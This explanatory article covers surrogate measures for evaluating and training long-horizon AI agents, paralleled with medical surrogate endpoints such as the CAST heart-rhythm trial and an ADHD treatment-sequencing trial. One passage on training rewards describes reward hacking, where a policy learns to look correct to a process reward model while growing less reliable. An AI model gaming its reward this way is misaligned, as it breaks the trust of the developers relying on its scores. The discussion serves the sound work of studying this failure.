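# Using intermediate outcomes to evaluate and train long-horizon AI agents

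## Intermediate outcomes, final outcomes and the ways one can replace the other

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a click, a shell command or a search query, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on such agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions between the starting state and completion. A long-horizon agent works on tasks that need hundreds of these steps.

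The final outcome of a long-horizon task is the result that ultimately matters, and it arrives after the last action. An intermediate outcome is anything someone measures after an action and before the final outcome, such as a passed test or a judge's score of a single step. When developers use an intermediate outcome in place of the final one, it becomes a surrogate. Surrogates are attractive because they come early and there are many of them. Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on what the developer uses it for.

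### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes a good example. A researcher who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford asks the agent to claim the costs back. The agent reads the reimbursement policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (step 9). It opens two Airbnb receipts in the mailbox (steps 97 and 102), one of which lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total that belongs on the form. It finds the employee number, which is in neither the request nor any email, in an old expense report (step 139). The agent then checks the amounts against bank records, writes a short program that assembles three attachments, fills in the form and submits it at step 492. The run took 493 steps across five applications and scored 0.76 out of 1. The agent made small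 errors in the location for the daily allowance and left out a few attachment images.

Under pass/fail grading, this run fails, and so does the run of an agent that never opens the mailbox. The grade doesn't show that this agent got the employee number right and the allowance location wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore scores each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. They all apply to the final state, so they give more detail about a run, but only after it ends.

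Measuring final outcomes is also expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks. The average run lasted 88.9 minutes and used 9.8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Depending on the model, a task cost about $3.60 to $26. The strongest configuration on *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $72 per task and completed a fifth of the tasks. Detecting an improvement from 20% to 25% at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power would take roughly 1,100 independent runs of each version, costing nearly $160,000 in total.

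A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information. For tasks where the agent writes a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the yield at under one bit per million tokens, whereas ordinary text prediction offers around three bits per token. A result carries a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. At the 6.4% average pass rate that Li and colleagues measured, it carries about a third of a bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, makes much the same count. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about success may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a web comment. The low yield explains why training on final outcomes is expensive, but it doesn't show that such training fails.

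### Trajectories, values and credit

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) is the full record of one attempt, where each s is a state, meaning the history so far and the condition of the computer, and each a is an action. R(τ) is the trajectory's final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. For these agents, the policy is the language model.

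The Q-function is the expected final outcome of taking an action now and following the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = E[R(τ) | s, a, then π]. If the outcome is pass or fail, Q is the probability of success. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the expense agent succeeds 30% of the time from some state, and 45% of the time after opening the old report from there, opening the report has an advantage of 0.15.

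Credit assignment means working out which actions caused the result, by turning a single R(τ) into a credit cₜ for each step t. Outcome supervision trains or selects by R(τ) alone. Process supervision uses scores for the individual steps, r₁, …, rₙ. A process reward model (PRM) produces such scores.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular outcome-supervised method, runs several attempts at one task and credits each with its result minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, every token the model wrote in those two receives +0.75, and every token in the other six receives −0.25. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that this is a proper estimate of the advantage provided that the whole response counts as one action, but it doesn't distinguish between the steps within the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment,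 gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Mistakes in successful runs are also rewarded. These errors in credit tend to cancel over enough runs, because useful actions appear more often in successful ones, but running enough attempts is impractical on long tasks.

One can also measure an advantage directly. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026) restore the environment to its state just before a stretch of actions and let the agent finish several times from there. They do the same from just after the stretch, then subtract the first success rate from the second. Doing this for every step of the expense claim, with eight continuations per state, would take almost 4,000 partial runs, and each difference could still have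 a standard error of 25 percentage points. Jung and colleagues therefore have a model pick one promising stretch and test only that.

### Two meanings of a good step

A "good" step may be one that is correct by some standard, such as valid algebra or an account code that matches the policy, or one that raises the chance of final success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "process reward model" (PRM) only for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and calls a model that predicts future success a value model. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's quality as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, and calls that a process reward too.

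A step can easily be correct but useless. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that restates the question, which introduces no error but brings the answer no closer. A step can also be invalid but lead to the right answer, as when a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. Unlike the chance of success on a single problem, a standard of correctness applies to other problems too.

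For agents, it is often unclear what the standard should be. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that must leave the page and log in before it can post a comment. Scoring steps by closeness to the target page would penalize that step, even though the agent can't comment without it. Xi and colleagues conclude that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. That seems right for navigation, where a back button undoes most mistakes, but too strong for the expense claim, where an account code is clearly right or wrong.

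The chance of success depends on which model completes the solution. A very capable model can solve the problem even after a useless step, so under that model nearly every step has an advantage near zero. Advantages are also near zero under a very weak model, because it fails from any step. Setlur and colleagues therefore choose the completing model carefully. Because advantage estimates depend on the model, they also go out of date as training changes the policy.

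This distinction affects how well a step scorer finds errors. Zhang and colleagues trained one scorer on labels from sampled continuations, which track future success, and another on human labels of correctness. The scorer trained on human labels was much better at finding the first wrong step, with an F1 (a combined accuracy score) of 56.5 against 40.1. The scorer trained on continuation labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight answers, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%, but that lead deserves little weight because a plain majority vote over the eight answers reached 66.2%.

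### Four uses, each harder than the last

The least demanding use of an intermediate outcome is tracking progress. The measure has to do little more than rise as work gets done and fall when work is lost, so a constant bias does no harm. Of the 782 runs that Li and colleagues graded, 491 earned partial credit without passing, and pass/fail grading would lump them together with the 241 that achieved next to nothing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that repeated checkpoints can also show whether an agent is still advancing, has stalled or has undone its own work.

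Comparing agents is harder because the bias has to be the same for every agent. It may well differ if one agent collects easy points on every task while another earns points on fewer tasks but completes them. Across the 17 models that Li and colleagues evaluated, average partial score and pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.74. Some of that correlation is built in, since a solved task also adds full marks to the partial score. Ten of the models solved no tasks under the strictest threshold. Partial scores can rank these ten, but the ranking can't be checked against final outcomes because all ten are tied at zero.

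An agent choosing its next action must rank options it has not yet taken, and a score that ranks whole agents perfectly may still misrank two options at the step that decides the task. Past logs can be misleading about which actions help. If an agent runs the test suite only after fixing the bug, test runs precede success in its logs, but running them sooner would not fix anything. More generally, Zhang proves that if a log omits a condition that influenced the choice of action, it may be impossible to tell from the log even whether the action helped or hurt. Comparing actions from the same restored state avoids this problem, and Zhang treats PRMs and model judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against such comparisons. Search adds another difficulty because it compares actions from different states. In a worked example by Setlur and colleagues, ranking by Q keeps an action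 that lowers the chance of success by 5 points, because the action starts from a promising state, and discards one that raises it by 20.

A training reward needs all of this and must also stay accurate as the policy changes in response to it. Training shifts the policy toward whatever scores well, including behavior that did not exist when the measure was validated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a PRM which rewards plausible-looking steps can teach a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A bad reward changes the model and so affects every later task, whereas a bad score used only to choose an action affects that one action. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that developers may grade agents by the same notions of progress they trained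 them on, which would make a shared error hard to notice, but they know of no demonstrated case.

### A check that picks the wrong option

An invented example shows how a sensible check can favor the less successful method. Suppose an automatic check at step 300 tests whether the expense agent has filled in every field on the form, and the agent can work in two ways. Option A fills in likely account codes immediately and passes 90% of the time. Option B looks up each code in the policy and often hasn't finished by step 300, so it passes 60% of the time. Claims that pass the check succeed 40% of the time under A and 80% under B. Claims that fail the check never succeed under either option.

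A scores clearly higher than B on the check, but it achieves the final outcome in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of runs, compared with 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% for B.

Passing predicts success under both options, but passing runs succeed twice as often under B. A developer who pooled equal numbers of runs from each option would miss this difference. They would find that 56% of passing runs succeed and no failing run does, and might reasonably call the check excellent. If the success rate after a pass had been the same for both options, the option that passed more often would also have succeeded more often. Instead it succeeded less often, a kind of reversal that statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

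The check can still be used to track progress, since a pass is a good sign whichever way the agent works. Using it to compare A with B, or to choose between them, loses 12 percentage points. Using it as a training reward would push the agent toward A, and nothing in the reward would stop a pass from becoming worth even less.

No amount of data on passes alone would expose the problem. Someone has to run both options to the end, and has to do this for many pairs before trusting the check on a new one. Clinical statisticians have done this kind of work for decades. It can take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so trials measure blood pressure or tumor size in the meantime. Once the later results come in, statisticians can test whether effects on the early measure predicted effects on survival. They have also studied sequences of treatments, finding the best rule for the last decision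 first and then working backward. Because patients cannot restart from a saved state, as some agents can, medicine has had to rely on randomization and long follow-up. Researchers can use both methods when an agent works in an environment that nobody can rewind.

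## Heart-rhythm drugs and the testing of surrogate endpoints in medicine

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start too early in the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors who had many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs removed most of the beats in most patients. A day's recording on a portable monitor could show whether a drug suppressed the beats. Showing that it saved lives would take thousands of patients and several years, so suppression became a surrogate for survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) later tested whether the drugs reduced deaths.

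### Why doctors trusted suppression

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites earlier studies in which frequent extra heartbeats predicted death even after adjusting for how well the heart pumped. A causal link was also plausible because a badly timed beat can set off the chaotic rhythm that causes sudden death.

The evidence about the drugs themselves was thinner. Beta blockers lengthened survival, but it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing extra beats, according to the trial sponsor's account, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Trials of other rhythm drugs had measured only the beats. A 1983 systematic review found no evidence that these drugs reduced deaths, but doctors kept prescribing them, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. The US Food and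 Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two newer drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and some less severe ones with symptoms, but doctors also used them widely for harmless extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

### The trial

Enrollment began in June 1987 at 27 centers, with a target of 4,400 patients. Patients had to have at least six premature heartbeats an hour, few or no symptoms, and a weakly pumping heart. Their ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out at each beat, had to be 55% or less if they were within 90 days of their heart attack, and 40% or less after that.

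Each patient first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and both doctor and patient knew which. Patients continued in the trial only if a drug removed at least 80% of the premature beats and 90% of the short runs of rapid beats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%) met this standard. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

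This design favored the surrogate, because every patient in the comparison had already responded to treatment. The planners also expected the drugs to help. They chose a one-sided statistical test, which checks only for a benefit, because demonstrating harm was not the main aim.

In April 1989, after an average of ten months, the safety board found that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped both drugs that month. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. These deaths divide by cause as follows.

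| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for these nonfatal problems would have had no more warning than one watching the extra beats.

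Moricizine had not shown clear harm, so the investigators continued testing it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they changed the design so that patients took either moricizine or a placebo from the first day, without anyone knowing which. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. Under the original design, these early deaths would have occurred before randomization, when there was no placebo group for comparison. Over the longer term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators stopped this trial early as well.

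### What went wrong

Nobody has established exactly how the drugs caused deaths. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) reviews the main hypothesis. All three drugs block sodium channels, which slows the electrical wave that makes the heart contract. Normally the wave dies out because the tissue behind it needs time to recover. In a scarred heart, the wave can instead travel around a loop and return to its starting point after the tissue there has recovered, setting it off again. The loop must be longer than the wave, whose length is its speed multiplied by the tissue's recovery time. A slower wave is shorter, so it fits into smaller loops. A drug could therefore suppress the beats that trigger a fatal rhythm while making the heart more likely to sustain that rhythm once it starts.

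The number of deaths the drugs caused outside the trial is disputed. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate of tens of thousands a year in the United States at the peak of their use. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues compared sales with national death rates from coronary disease and found no rise in the death rates when sales peaked. They ruled out an increase of 6,000 or more deaths a year. If all 200,000 users had faced the excess risk seen in the trial, there would have been about 9,400 extra deaths within ten months, but many users, unlike the trial's patients, had never had a heart attack.

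That uncertainty also makes it unclear how far the result extends. Flecainide now carries a boxed warning for patients with a previous heart attack and a weak heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended the finding to other heart conditions that CAST did not study. CAST showed that suppressing irregular heartbeats was a bad surrogate for these drugs in these patients, but it could not show whether the same is true for other drugs or patients.

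### Prentice's condition

In the year of CAST's preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal criteria for a surrogate, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Prentice wanted a measure for which a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatment has no effect on the final outcome". Let A be the treatment (1 if given, 0 if not), S the surrogate and Y the final outcome. Textbooks usually list four criteria:

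1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | A) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the final outcome: P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y).
3. The surrogate and the final outcome are associated: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Given the surrogate, the final outcome is independent of treatment: P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

The fourth criterion is the most important. It requires that two patients with the same surrogate value have the same outlook, whichever treatment produced that value. The form check in the expense-claim example fails this criterion because a pass was a better sign under one option than under the other.

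If both S and Y are pass or fail and the treatment is randomized, the fourth criterion gives a simple formula:

effect on Y = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × effect on S

When passing is a good sign, the term in brackets is positive. A treatment that improves the surrogate must then improve the final outcome, so the surrogate paradox cannot occur.

Verifying the criterion requires final outcomes from treated and untreated patients, which means running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. The criterion is also an equality, and failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. In CAST, a statistician would have had to split 78 deaths by treatment and again by level of suppression. Meeting the criterion with one drug is also weak evidence that the surrogate will meet it with the next, which may act on the body in other ways.

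Comparing patients with equal surrogate values also undoes the randomization. Suppose two patients both have very few extra heartbeats, one on flecainide and the other on placebo. The patient on placebo naturally has few, but the one on flecainide might have thousands a day without the drug. If the patient on flecainide is more likely to die, the cause could be the drug or the sicker heart. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that randomizing a treatment does not remove common causes of the surrogate and the final outcome. They also show that some stricter criteria, such as the correlation between a treatment's effects on each patient's surrogate and final outcome, could not be checked even with infinitely many trials, because each patient is either treated or not and nobody ever sees both results.

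### How the paradox arises

A small model separates the possible causes. Let U be a patient's underlying health, and suppose that

S = aA + U + noise

Y = bS + cA + dU + noise

The treatment's total effect on Y is ab + c, where ab is the effect through the surrogate S and c is the effect that bypasses it. Underlying health doesn't appear in this total, although it may produce nearly all of the correlation between S and Y.

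A bypassing effect causes the paradox when c is negative and larger in magnitude than ab. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.8, the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 but lowers the final outcome by 0.3. The sodium-channel hypothesis proposes an effect of this kind. Beta blockers seem to have had a beneficial bypassing effect, since Maloney notes that they improved survival, apparently without relying on suppressing extra beats. Ranking drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would have overrated encainide and underrated beta blockers.

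A common cause of S and Y can produce the paradox even without a bypass. For example, a damaged heart may both produce extra beats and kill the patient. S and Y can then be strongly associated even if b is zero, in which case suppressing the beats achieves nothing. If b is slightly negative, suppressing them does harm. In CAST, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% less risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and about a third less after adjustment for other differences. This comparison would have wrongly made the drugs appear to save lives.

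Averages can also mislead. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 2 points in half of patients, and each extra point lowers their final outcome by 1. In the other half, the drug doesn't change the surrogate, but each extra point would raise the final outcome by 3. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the surrogate by 1 point, and an extra point would raise the final outcome by 1. Yet the drug lowers the final outcome by 1 on average, because it lowers it by 2 in the first half and leaves it unchanged in the second.

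Using several early measures instead of one makes it more likely that they cover every route by which a treatment affects the final outcome. Margueritte and colleagues combine several early measures into one score, chosen so that the treatment's effect on the score best matches its effect on the final outcome for each type of patient. Their method still assumes a version of Prentice's fourth criterion, as does the surrogate index, an older method that predicts a late outcome from several early ones.

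### Association across patients and across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues took a more empirical approach in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments* (2000). Instead of asking whether one trial satisfies a strict condition, they collected many trials that had measured both outcomes. For patient j in trial i, they modeled

Sᵢⱼ = mᵢ + αᵢAᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

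Yᵢⱼ = nᵢ + βᵢAᵢⱼ + fᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ is its effect on the final outcome. The terms e and f are what remains for each patient after accounting for the trial and the treatment.

Individual-level surrogacy is the squared correlation between e and f. It is high when patients who do unusually well on the surrogate also do unusually well on the final outcome. Trial-level surrogacy, or trial-level R², is the share of the variation in βᵢ explained by the surrogate results, chiefly αᵢ. It is high when treatments that do more for the surrogate also do more for the final outcome. A doctor using the surrogate to give a patient a prognosis needs high individual-level surrogacy, but anyone using it to choose between treatments needs high trial-level surrogacy.

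In trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, survival without recurrence at three years is a good surrogate for overall survival at five. Daniel Sargent and colleagues (2005) tested it by pooling 18 trials with 20,898 patients. The treatment effects on the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.92, or an R² of about 0.85. In 23 of 25 comparisons, both outcomes led to the same conclusion about the treatment.

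In breast cancer, pathological complete response, meaning that the surgeon finds no cancer left to remove after drug treatment, is a bad surrogate endpoint for survival. Patricia Cortazar and colleagues (2014) pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients and found that patients with a complete response died at about a third of the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.36). But a drug's effect on the complete response rate did not reliably predict its effect on survival. The trial-level R² was only 0.03 for survival without recurrence or similar events, and 0.24 for overall survival.

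One likely explanation is that a complete response identifies patients whose tumors were easier to treat in the first place. Another is that many of the new treatments raised the response rate only a little, leaving little variation to analyze. The confidence interval for overall survival ran from 0.00 to 0.70, despite nearly 12,000 patients, because a trial-level analysis of 12 trials has about 12 data points. The same limit applies to language-model products, where each product change provides about one data point.

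A high R² also depends on which treatments were in the sample. Sargent's trials all tested chemotherapy based on the same drug, fluorouracil, and the correlation might not hold for a treatment that works differently. For example, if researchers had validated arrhythmia suppression as a surrogate in trials of beta blockers, the surrogate would still have failed for sodium-channel blockers.

### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

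Regulators often have to decide before such evidence exists. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments, if an early measure such as tumor shrinkage suggests that a benefit is reasonably likely. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports that the FDA has withdrawn accelerated approval for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020.

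That count is of little use for estimating the failure rate without the number of approvals. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, sometimes because the drug had delayed tumor growth, which is another surrogate.

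The other 57% may still work, since some confirmatory trials were still running and others had not measured survival well enough to settle the question. Patients with few options may also reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one in six years. The weak point is the follow-up, because a surrogate remains a guess until someone checks it against the final outcome, however long the drug is on sale. Since 2023, the FDA has said in draft guidance that it expects confirmatory trials to be underway when it grants approval.

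Li and Wei add that a surrogate may work for one group of patients and fail for another. An average across all patients would hide this difference, which is especially important when doctors use the surrogate to decide whom to treat.

### Treatment rules learned from a surrogate

So far the question has been whether a treatment works on average. A treatment rule instead decides for each patient, using what the doctor knows beforehand, and so is a simple policy. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, study what happens when someone learns the rule from a surrogate. In their first example, X is a characteristic that half the patients have, a coin flip decides the treatment A, and

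S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

where each noise term is independent and has a variance of 1. Treatment raises everyone's surrogate by 1 and lowers everyone's final outcome by 1. Since A and X each have a variance of 1/4, the covariance of S and Y is (α² − 1)/4 and the variance of each is (α² + 5)/4. Their correlation is therefore

(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

At α = 10, the correlation is 99/105, or about 0.94. A developer who saw it would probably trust the surrogate and decide to treat everyone, which would harm every patient. Checking treated and untreated patients separately doesn't help, because the correlation within each group is even higher, at 0.96. The problem shows up only among patients with the same X, where the correlation is −0.2. X affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and this hides the treatment's opposite effects on them.

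Xu and colleagues propose judging a surrogate by the decisions it leads to. Let π_Y be the best rule for the final outcome and π_S the best rule for the surrogate. Surrogate regret is the loss from using the wrong one:

R = E[Y(π_Y)] − E[Y(π_S)]

In the example, π_Y treats nobody and π_S treats everybody, so the regret is 1. In general, regret is the sum of the sizes of the treatment effects for all patients on whom the two rules disagree. A surrogate that is wrong only where treatment makes almost no difference has low regret, even if it is often wrong.

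If the treatment's effects on the surrogate S and the final outcome Y always have the same sign, the two rules agree and the regret is zero. This is not guaranteed when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Suppose treatment raises both the surrogate and the final outcome by 3 in half of patients (type 0). In the rest (type 1), it raises the surrogate by 5 and the final outcome by 1. If there is only enough treatment for half the patients, choosing those with the largest gain on the surrogate gives it all to type 1, and the final outcome improves by an average of 0.5 across all patients. Treating type 0 instead would improve it by 1.5, and choosing patients at random would improve it by 1.

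An agent choosing its next action always has a budget of this kind, because it can take only one. Even if a step score correctly separates helpful actions from harmful ones, an agent that relies on it may still pick the least helpful of the good ones.

Estimating surrogate regret requires final outcomes, but they need not come from the same patients whose surrogates were measured. Xu and colleagues combine one dataset that has treatments and final outcomes with another that has treatments and surrogates. Both datasets must record the same patient characteristics and come from the same population. Researchers can therefore use a small study that waits for final outcomes to check a larger, faster study that measures only surrogates.

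### AI predictions as surrogates

Researchers have begun to use the output of AI models as a surrogate. The FDA has approved an AI system for reading liver biopsies in trials of a fatty-liver disease. It automates a measurement that pathologists already made, so the main question is whether it reads the slides correctly. Using a model to predict a distant outcome is riskier. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers train the model on data from untreated patients, then apply it to recordings from before and after a treatment and take the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect.

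A model that is highly accurate on untreated patients can still misjudge a treatment's effect on heart failure. That effect must also show up in the recording, in a form the model has learned to interpret. Dean and colleagues point out that nobody can test this assumption without final outcomes for treated patients. They propose observing the final outcome for a small number of treated patients, estimating the model's average error, and using it to correct the estimate for everyone else.

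## A trial of treatment sequences for children with ADHD

Xu and colleagues studied treatment rules that involve one decision per patient. Doctors often make several. They start a treatment, see how the patient is doing after some weeks, and then continue, increase or change the treatment. The early result can guide the next treatment and serve as a surrogate for judging the first one. In a trial of children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the first treatment with the better early results led to worse classroom behavior at the end of the school year.

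Children with ADHD find it unusually hard to pay attention, sit still or wait their turn. Stimulant drugs and behavioral treatment both work. In behavioral treatment, parents and teachers learn to set clear goals and reward children for meeting them. Before this trial, professional bodies disagreed about which treatment should come first, and nobody had systematically compared the two orders.

### Rules for a sequence of treatments

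A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules for choosing each treatment based on the patient's history so far. In reinforcement learning, this is called a policy. *A "SMART" Design for Building Individualized Treatment Sequences* (Lei, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2012) credits the term "dynamic treatment regime" to James Robins (1986) and to Susan Murphy and colleagues (2001).

In one example, a drug court starts low-risk offenders on weekly group counseling and holds court hearings only when needed. Staff review their progress every month. Those who miss two or more counseling sessions without an excuse move to a hearing every two weeks. Those who attend but fail two or more drug tests get individual counseling twice a week instead. Attendance and test results are tailoring variables, measurements used to choose the next treatment.

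A measurement can predict how much a treatment helps without being a tailoring variable. In *Experimental Design and Primary Data Analysis Methods for Comparing Adaptive Interventions*, Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues give the example of an intensive therapy that works better than a lighter one for both men and women, but helps women more. Everyone should get the intensive therapy, so a patient's sex doesn't affect the decision. Similarly, a progress score that predicts an agent's success helps to choose the next action only if the best action depends on the score.

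A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) provides the data for building such rules. It randomizes participants at the start and can randomize them again at later decision points. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* (Dai and Shete, 2016) credits the design to Murphy, who built on work by Lavori and Dawson. Unlike some AI agents, a child can't be restarted from a saved point, so comparing sequences of treatments requires randomizing many children.

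Researchers could instead run separate trials, first to find the best initial treatment and then to test further treatments in people it had not helped. This approach can miss delayed effects, in which the benefit of the first treatment depends on what follows it. A treatment that looks worse after eight weeks may make the next treatment work better, but the researchers would have dropped it before they could find out. Lei and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a trial of non-responders are probably more motivated than non-responders in general. These volunteers would also have to recall how closely they had followed their earlier treatment, whereas in a SMART the researchers record this at the time.

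A SMART helps researchers construct a regime, but it doesn't confirm that the finished regime works. To test that, Lei and colleagues recommend an ordinary randomized trial that compares the regime with a suitable alternative.

### How the ADHD trial worked

*Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that enrolled 152 children aged 5 to 12 and treated them for one school year. *Q-Learning* (Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues), an earlier analysis of the same trial, reports 149 children. At the start of the year, the researchers randomly assigned each child to a low dose of medication or to low-intensity behavioral treatment. The medication was long-acting methylphenidate, a stimulant, usually at 10 mg a day. The behavioral treatment combined eight group sessions for parents with a daily report card, on which the teacher scored a few goals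 chosen for that child. Parents rewarded good scores at home.

After eight weeks, and every month from then on, staff checked whether each child needed more treatment. Children needed more treatment at school if they had met less than 75% of their behavior goals and their teachers still rated them as impaired in at least one area. Two clinicians who did not know the child's first treatment had to agree. The researchers then randomized the child again, either to more of the same treatment or to the other treatment on top of the first. Children who were doing well stayed on their first treatment. Staff judged the need for treatment at home separately.

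The trial therefore contains four regimes, two for each first treatment. A child who did well on behavioral treatment alone counts toward both regimes that start with it, because both would have treated that child identically. A child who did not respond counts toward only one, so responders are overrepresented in each regime. If 60 out of 100 children respond to a first treatment, about 20 of the other 40 go on to each second treatment. Responders then make up 75% of the children who followed each regime, instead of 60%, and the regime looks better than it is. Pelham and colleagues corrected for this by giving each responder a weight of 2 and each non-responder a weight of 4. These weights are the inverse of the chance of following a given regime, which is one half for responders, who were randomized once, and one quarter for non-responders, who were randomized twice.

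### Better early response, worse behavior

Medication was the better start, judged by early response. By the end of the year, 47% of the children who started with medication had needed more treatment at school, compared with 67% of those who started with behavioral treatment.

The main final outcome was how often children broke classroom rules, which independent observers counted during 40-minute visits. At the last visit, children who had started with medication broke 12.6 rules an hour, and those who had started with behavioral treatment broke 8.4, a third fewer. Choosing the first treatment based on early response would therefore have led to more rule-breaking.

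One reason is that a failed check was a bad sign for children who started with medication but hardly one for children who started with behavioral treatment. Children who failed after starting with medication ended the year at 14.5 or 17.1 violations an hour, depending on what they got next, both well above the average for everyone who started with medication. Those who failed after starting with behavioral treatment ended at 6.6 or 9.4, on either side of their group's average. The form check in the expense-claim example had the same problem.

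The four regimes compare as follows.

| First treatment | If the child needs more | Rule violations per hour | Times sent out of class for discipline, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | More behavioral treatment | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioral | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication | Higher dose | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioral treatment | 14.3 | 5.5 |

The best regime depends on the outcome. Pelham and colleagues preferred behavioral treatment followed by medication, which did best on most of their measures, but sticking with behavioral treatment led to the fewest rule violations. Starting with medication and adding behavioral treatment did worst on nearly every measure, although it uses the same two treatments as the regime they preferred.

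Attendance may explain why the order mattered. Families who started with behavioral treatment attended an average of six of the eight parent sessions. Among families who were offered the sessions only after medication had not helped enough, 60% attended none, and the average was 1.9. Parents who had already tried medication for their child may have been reluctant to start something that took much more effort. Pelham and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a large depression study, where 71% of adults whom an antidepressant had not helped enough chose not to try cognitive behavior therapy.

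If this explanation is right, starting with medication had a delayed drawback that no check at week eight could have detected. However, the two groups in the attendance figures aren't directly comparable. One includes every family that started with behavioral treatment, while the other includes only families whose children did poorly on medication. The second group also started the sessions later in the school year, so the sessions had less time to work.

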